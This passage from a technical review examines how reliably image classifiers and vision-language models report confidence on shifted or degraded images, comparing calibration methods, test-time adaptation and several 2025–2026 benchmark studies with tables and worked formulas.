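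In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on undamaged images. They adapted CLIP with five methods and tested it on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and sketches. The table gives averages over the four sets, in percent.

| Method | What it adapts | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with one fitted temperature | ECE with ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 5.0 | – | – |
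| TPT | Text that describes the classes | 59.8 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| TDA | Store of features from earlier test images | 58.5 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| TPS | Embeddings that represent the classes | 63.2 | 28.5 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| DPE | Embeddings that represent the classes | 63.9 | 22.4 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| DLAE | Logits | 64.1 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 6.7 |

TPS raised accuracy by 6 points and ECE by more than 23. Changed answers explain only part of the rise in ECE. On ImageNet-A, Jiang and colleagues separately examined the images whose answer stayed the same, which made up 61% to 90% of the total for the four methods they examined. Accuracy on these images could not change, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 points and ECE by 9 to 20.

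The correction ZAEC uses the model's prediction before adaptation as a reference. If adaptation has lowered the entropy of a prediction, ZAEC raises the temperature for that image just enough to restore the original entropy, without changing the adapted model's answer. The method needs no labels. For all five ways of adapting the model, it had a lower average expected calibration error (ECE) than a single fitted temperature.

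ZAEC restores the original model's entropy, so it depends on that model having a sensible level of uncertainty. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, CLIP was underconfident. DPE raised its confidence and so reduced its ECE from 5.1% to 1.7%, but ZAEC brought the ECE back up to 5.4%. The opposite problem seems likely on badly corrupted images, where restoring the original model's entropy would also restore any overconfidence it had.

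A temperature fitted on clean data can leave confidence badly calibrated when the model and the images both keep changing. Nam and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 images at the highest severity, with one type of corruption following another. With a clean temperature, the adapting ResNets had an ECE of 45% to 61%, while two vision transformers stayed below 10%. The style-based consistency check from the previous section had an average ECE of 5.5% across all of these models. The corresponding ImageNet-C results may be unreliable. For ten of the twelve combinations of model and adaptation method, the ECE of temperature scaling is identical whether the corruption changes or stays fixed, although the accuracies differ, which suggests a copying error.

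Adaptation does not have to work by making predictions more certain. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) uses energy to adjust the network's features and leaves the final classifier unchanged. It reports that calibration error fell as the model adapted. If others confirm this, the damage to calibration comes from minimising entropy rather than from adaptation itself.

### Better answers or only better confidence

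The methods divide according to whether they can correct a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy on shifted images | Confidence on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling on clean images | Unchanged | Usually better, sometimes worse |
| Temperature scaling or energy-based calibration with unrelated images | Unchanged | Better for single models, often worse for ensembles |
| Density-aware calibration with temperature scaling | Unchanged | Mixed |
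| ReCalX | Unchanged | Much better if the strength is known |
| Label smoothing with entropy regularisation | No consistent change | Better without recalibration |
| Starting from a foundation model | Higher | Better |
| Ensemble | Usually higher | Usually better |
| Test-time adaptation by minimising entropy | Usually higher | Usually worse without a further correction |

Data augmentation is another method that raises accuracy, at least on corrupted images. Adversarial training is harder to classify because it lowers confidence but often also reduces accuracy on clean images.

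An ensemble's gain in accuracy also has a running cost, because the system has to run several networks on every image.

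## How reliable is the confidence of vision-language models on degraded images?

When CLIP is used as a classifier, it gives a probability to each name on a fixed list. Many newer vision-language models instead take an image and a question and write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An answer of several tokens has no single softmax confidence, so researchers have to construct a confidence score for the whole answer.

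### Three sources of a confidence score

Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The internal confidence of an answer combines the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, often by averaging them:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image with its question, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens. The average can overstate the model's confidence in the whole answer. Suppose a model gives "cheese" a probability of 50% and then gives "plate" 99% once it has written "cheese". Its chance of writing "cheese plate" is about 50%, but the average is about 75%. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because researchers can compare the probabilities of the option letters.

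Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of the answer, so it need not match the token probabilities.

The other approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answer stays the same. If the answer is a single letter and the random draws follow the model's probabilities, this only gives a noisier estimate of the letter's probability. Repetition is more useful when the provider hides the probabilities, or when the model reasons at length before answering and may reach a different answer each time. None of the four main studies below tests this approach on degraded images.

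Closed models, which run only on their provider's servers, do not all give users token probabilities. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, had none for GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision or Claude 3 Opus. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports token-level confidence for Gemini 2.5. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) found that logits were still unavailable for some commercial models, and it used the models' own labels of low, medium or high confidence. Without token probabilities or logits, users can still ask a model to state its confidence or repeat a question.

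### Stated confidence in three closed models

Borszukovszki and colleagues asked the three closed models 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 hard questions about scenes in Japan and 13 counting questions. They applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

On the easy questions, every model's average stated confidence was higher than its accuracy, for every corruption and severity. GPT-4V correctly found the tag on a sheep's ear in a photograph, with 95% confidence. With noise of severity 2 added to the photograph, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

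The expected calibration error (ECE) rose with severity in every case, though only slightly for blur and compression on the easy questions. The rise was clearer on the hard questions. A straight line accounted for 68% to 95% of the variation in ECE across severities, depending on the model and corruption. But each ECE comes from at most 36 answers, so small differences between models mean little.

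GPT-4V had the lowest ECE on both sets, but it also refused to answer the hard questions much more often than the other models did. The scores leave out refusals, so refusing can make a model look better calibrated even if its confidence in the remaining answers doesn't change. For example, a model that gives 95% confidence to all 29 answers and gets 12 right is overconfident by 54 points. If it refuses nine of the questions it would have got wrong, it is right on 12 of 20 and overconfident by 35 points. Refusing to answer a question about an unreadable image is sensible, but it is a different ability from giving an appropriate confidence level. The models seemed to find noise harder to recognise than blur, and they sometimes mistook noisy photographs for pointillist paintings.

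On the counting questions, the models had to give a range that would contain the true number 95% of the time. The ranges usually contained it less than 25% of the time, even on clean pictures. One of the 13 pictures had no correct answer, so the highest possible rate was 92%. The models' best guesses were often close, but their ranges were far too narrow.

### Stated and internal confidence in the same model

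With open models, researchers can compare both signals on the same answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. For each of 100 photographs, the models had to choose the right name for the food from four options.

Six kinds of degradation imitated the faults of phone pictures: JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt, and loss of detail from shrinking and enlarging. Each had three levels of severity. Including the clean photographs, there were 19 conditions and 3,800 answers. At the most severe low-light level, the software reduced brightness to 15% and added noise.

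The table shows how well each signal ranked Qwen2-VL's right answers above its wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The degraded conditions are at the highest severity unless marked otherwise.

| Condition | Wrong answers out of about 100 | Stated confidence | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Tilt | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
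| Motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, medium | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence hardly varied, averaging between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, so it was of little use for identifying wrong answers. The prompt may have contributed, because it contained a sample reply with a confidence of 85. Ferdous notes that other wording might give different results.

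Internal confidence was much better at detecting errors, but several of the figures are based on a single wrong answer. In those cases, an AUROC of 0.92 means only that the wrong answer had lower confidence than about 92% of the right ones. Ferdous calls the advantage of internal confidence statistically robust in four conditions where the two uncertainty ranges do not overlap. But each of those conditions had only one error, and resampling the same photographs can't show how a second error would have ranked. The evidence is better for motion blur and shrinking, which had seven and eight errors, and where the ranges also did not overlap.

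SmolVLM gave a usable stated confidence in only one of 15 attempts with different prompts. The AUROC of its internal confidence ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, but many of these values were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

At the most severe low-light setting, stated and internal confidence both fell much less than accuracy. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence fell by about 3 points and its internal confidence by about 6. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, while its internal confidence fell only from 94% to 84%. Ferdous therefore recommends a separate check of image quality before the image reaches the model.

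### Why temperature scaling did not help

Borszukovszki and colleagues suggested temperature scaling to correct overconfidence in the confidence that models state. Ferdous fitted a temperature to Qwen2-VL's stated confidence on clean photographs and got 0.5, which raises confidence. The fit raised it because the model was underconfident on these photographs, typically stating 90% but being right 99% of the time.

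For a single stated number, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A temperature of $T = 0.5$ turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, which raises a confidence of 90% to 98.8%. On clean images, the raised confidence almost exactly matches the accuracy, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.090 to 0.002. But in the strongest low light, the same formula raises confidence from 87% to about 98% while accuracy is only 22%, and the reported ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

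Calibration also worsened under the strongest glare, motion blur and shrinking, and under the medium level of low light. Accuracy was 93% or less in every condition where calibration worsened.

A temperature fitted on dark pictures would have calibrated the model better, but still poorly. As $T$ grows, every stated confidence moves towards 50%, so a model that is right 22% of the time would still be overconfident by 28 points. No temperature can improve error detection here, because the formula keeps the stated confidences in the same order.

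### Token probabilities can also stay near 100%

Internal confidence is sometimes less useful than it was for Qwen2-VL-2B. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger and newer model from the same family, had a token confidence of about 0.999 on practically every answer to a standard set of questions about photographs. Because the confidence barely varied, it couldn't be used to rank the answers by how likely they were to be correct.

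In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5% as more of its inputs became unreliable, while its average token confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. The test varied how many kinds of input were corrupted rather than how blurred or noisy an image was, so it is only indirect evidence of how image quality affects confidence.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering made their confidence less reliable. Six of the eight models with token-level data stayed at or near 100% confidence at every level of corruption. This may be because the reasoning text already contains a conclusion, which makes the final answer token easy to predict even when the conclusion is wrong.

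### Flatter answers and confidence errors

In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities of the answer options to measure two changes separately. They tested 13 open models on 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 corruptions at five severities. They chose questions on which three small models often changed their answers under corruption, so the losses are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions.

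Their uncertainty shift, $\Delta S$, is the change in the entropy of the option probabilities, scaled so that 1 means all options are equally likely. A positive value means a flatter distribution and a negative value a sharper one. Their calibration shift, $\Delta C$, is the change in the distance between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These invented cases show the four combinations, assuming that the other options share the remaining probability equally:

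| Answer, before and after | Confidence | Distribution | Distance from correctness | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 → 0.6 | Flatter | 0.1 → 0.4 | Degraded |
| Wrong | 0.6 → 0.9 | Sharper | 0.6 → 0.9 | Overconfident |
| Wrong | 0.9 → 0.6 | Flatter | 0.9 → 0.6 | Hesitant |
| Right | 0.6 → 0.9 | Sharper | 0.4 → 0.1 | Stable |

The robustness alignment score combines the two shifts, and higher is better:

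$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

The notation $[z]_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises overconfidence and the third penalises hesitation. The third term is questionable, because an operator would want lower confidence in a wrong answer.

The calibration shift also isn't a change in calibration in the usual sense, because it uses absolute error, which rewards overconfidence (see the discussion of proper scores).

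When confidence is near 100%, the average distance is close to the error rate, so the calibration shift mostly measures lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL lost 11.5 points of accuracy and had a calibration shift of 0.109. Gemma 3 lost 6.1 points and had a shift of 0.056.

All 13 models had higher average entropy on corrupted images, meaning their answer distributions were flatter, but the increases were small, between 0.011 and 0.071. Qwen2.5-VL's entropy rose the most, from 0.118 to 0.189. If every question had four options and the same spread of probabilities, this would correspond to confidence falling from about 97% to 95%, a much smaller drop than the one in accuracy.

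The findings by corruption use the combined score:

| Corruption | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Defocus, Gaussian, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur | Largest decline |
| Elastic distortion | Large decline |
| Impulse and shot noise | Large decline above severity 3 |
| JPEG compression | Mild |
| Brightness | Mild |
| Fog, frost and snow | Mild |

The score can't show whether a corruption did more to flatten the answer probabilities or to weaken the link between confidence and correctness. At severity 1, whether the probabilities became flatter or sharper depended on the model. For example, mild fog made SAIL-VL's probabilities sharper ($\Delta S = -0.026$) and Emu3's flatter ($+0.016$).

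At this severity, accuracy rose slightly in 28 combinations of model and corruption, most often with spatter, which imitates drops on the lens. Sui and colleagues call these gains accidental because the combined score was negative in every case. The size of the gains supports this interpretation, since chance could easily produce even the largest one, in which Falcon2 corrected 40 wrong answers under brightness and got 29 previously correct ones wrong.

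### BRUCE and scientific images

Diagrams and chemical structures are a harder test, because a blurred bond or letter can change the right answer. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested seven models on two sets of chemistry questions and one set of mathematical questions. They used blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping, each at four severities. In a separate test, they cut away increasingly large parts of the image from each side.

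Their main score, the robustness corruption index, averages four components with equal weight, and lower is better:

- The relative loss of accuracy.
- The absolute change in ECE.
- The relative loss of entropy.
- A weighted measure of the kinds of failure among answers that went from right to wrong.

The entropy component measures how varied the model's chosen answers are over the whole dataset, not how uncertain the model is about each answer. A model that picks A, B, C and D equally often has the highest possible entropy, even if it is 99% confident each time. If blur makes it answer A to everything, the entropy falls to zero, even if its confidence has dropped to 30%. Because the component needs only the chosen answers, it can be computed for closed models. It can reveal a habit of guessing one letter, but it can't identify which answers are doubtful.

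When a model provides no usable confidence, the index leaves out the ECE component and averages the other three. This can penalise or favour a model, although Rehman and Shafique write that it does neither. For example, if the other three components are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 and the change in ECE is 0.04, the index is 0.16 with ECE and 0.20 without it, so the model looks more robust if it provides its confidence. If the change in ECE were larger than the average of the other three, providing confidence would make the model look less robust. Because the index uses the absolute change in ECE, it also counts an improvement in calibration as damage.

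Here are the results for one of the chemistry sets, ScienceQA:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when corrupted | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 0.073 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 0.100 |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7% | 73.7% | 0.114 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% | 0.195 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 0.348 |

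ChemVLM's training in chemistry gave it no clear advantage in robustness. On the harder chemistry set, MMJEE, no model exceeded 22% on clean images.

Some results suggest a problem in the evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on clean MMJEE images but averaged 13.6% when parts of the images were missing. On ScienceQA, its accuracy was 58.5% on complete images and 68.7% on incomplete ones. Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error because repeated runs gave the same 0%, but a fault in reading the answers would also recur in each run. The paper also gives an index for the MMJEE case, although the relative loss of accuracy is undefined when clean accuracy is zero.

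### Accuracy and confidence under degradation

BRUCE does not report ECE separately, so readers can't tell from its ranking whether the models that lost less accuracy also had more reliable confidence. The other studies only partly answer this question.

Among the 13 models that Sui and colleagues tested, those that lost less accuracy also had a smaller calibration shift, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 calculated from the published figures. This is weak evidence of a link between robustness and calibration, since the shift mostly reflects the loss of accuracy. Models with higher accuracy on clean images tended to lose more points, partly because weak models had less to lose. Emu3 lost 4.1 points from 35.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL lost 11.5 points from 66.7%. If guessing gives 25%, Emu3 lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing and Qwen2.5-VL about 28%.

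In the two-model comparison, Qwen2-VL was more accurate than SmolVLM under the strongest glare (87% against 74%) and detected its own errors better (0.91 against 0.67). In the strongest low light, SmolVLM was more accurate. It was also less overconfident there, almost entirely because of its higher accuracy, since both models had an average internal confidence of roughly 83%.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample. It tested four open models with blurred images and misleading retrieved documents, and the documents did more damage than the blur. With both applied, InternVL3 was the most accurate (59.9%), but Qwen2-VL, with 54.8% accuracy, had the lowest ECE (0.156). LLaVA-1.6 had the highest ECE (0.303), although it was more accurate than the smaller LLaVA-0.5B (48.6% compared with 41.3%).

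There is even less evidence on the frontier models of 2026. BRUCE includes Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but does not give separate confidence figures for them. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on multiple-choice questions, but not on degraded images. Gemini was the most accurate model tested, at 82.7%, while Claude had the best Brier score and was better calibrated than Gemini. A limited search found no test that reports how well a 2026 frontier model's confidence matches its accuracy as images degrade.
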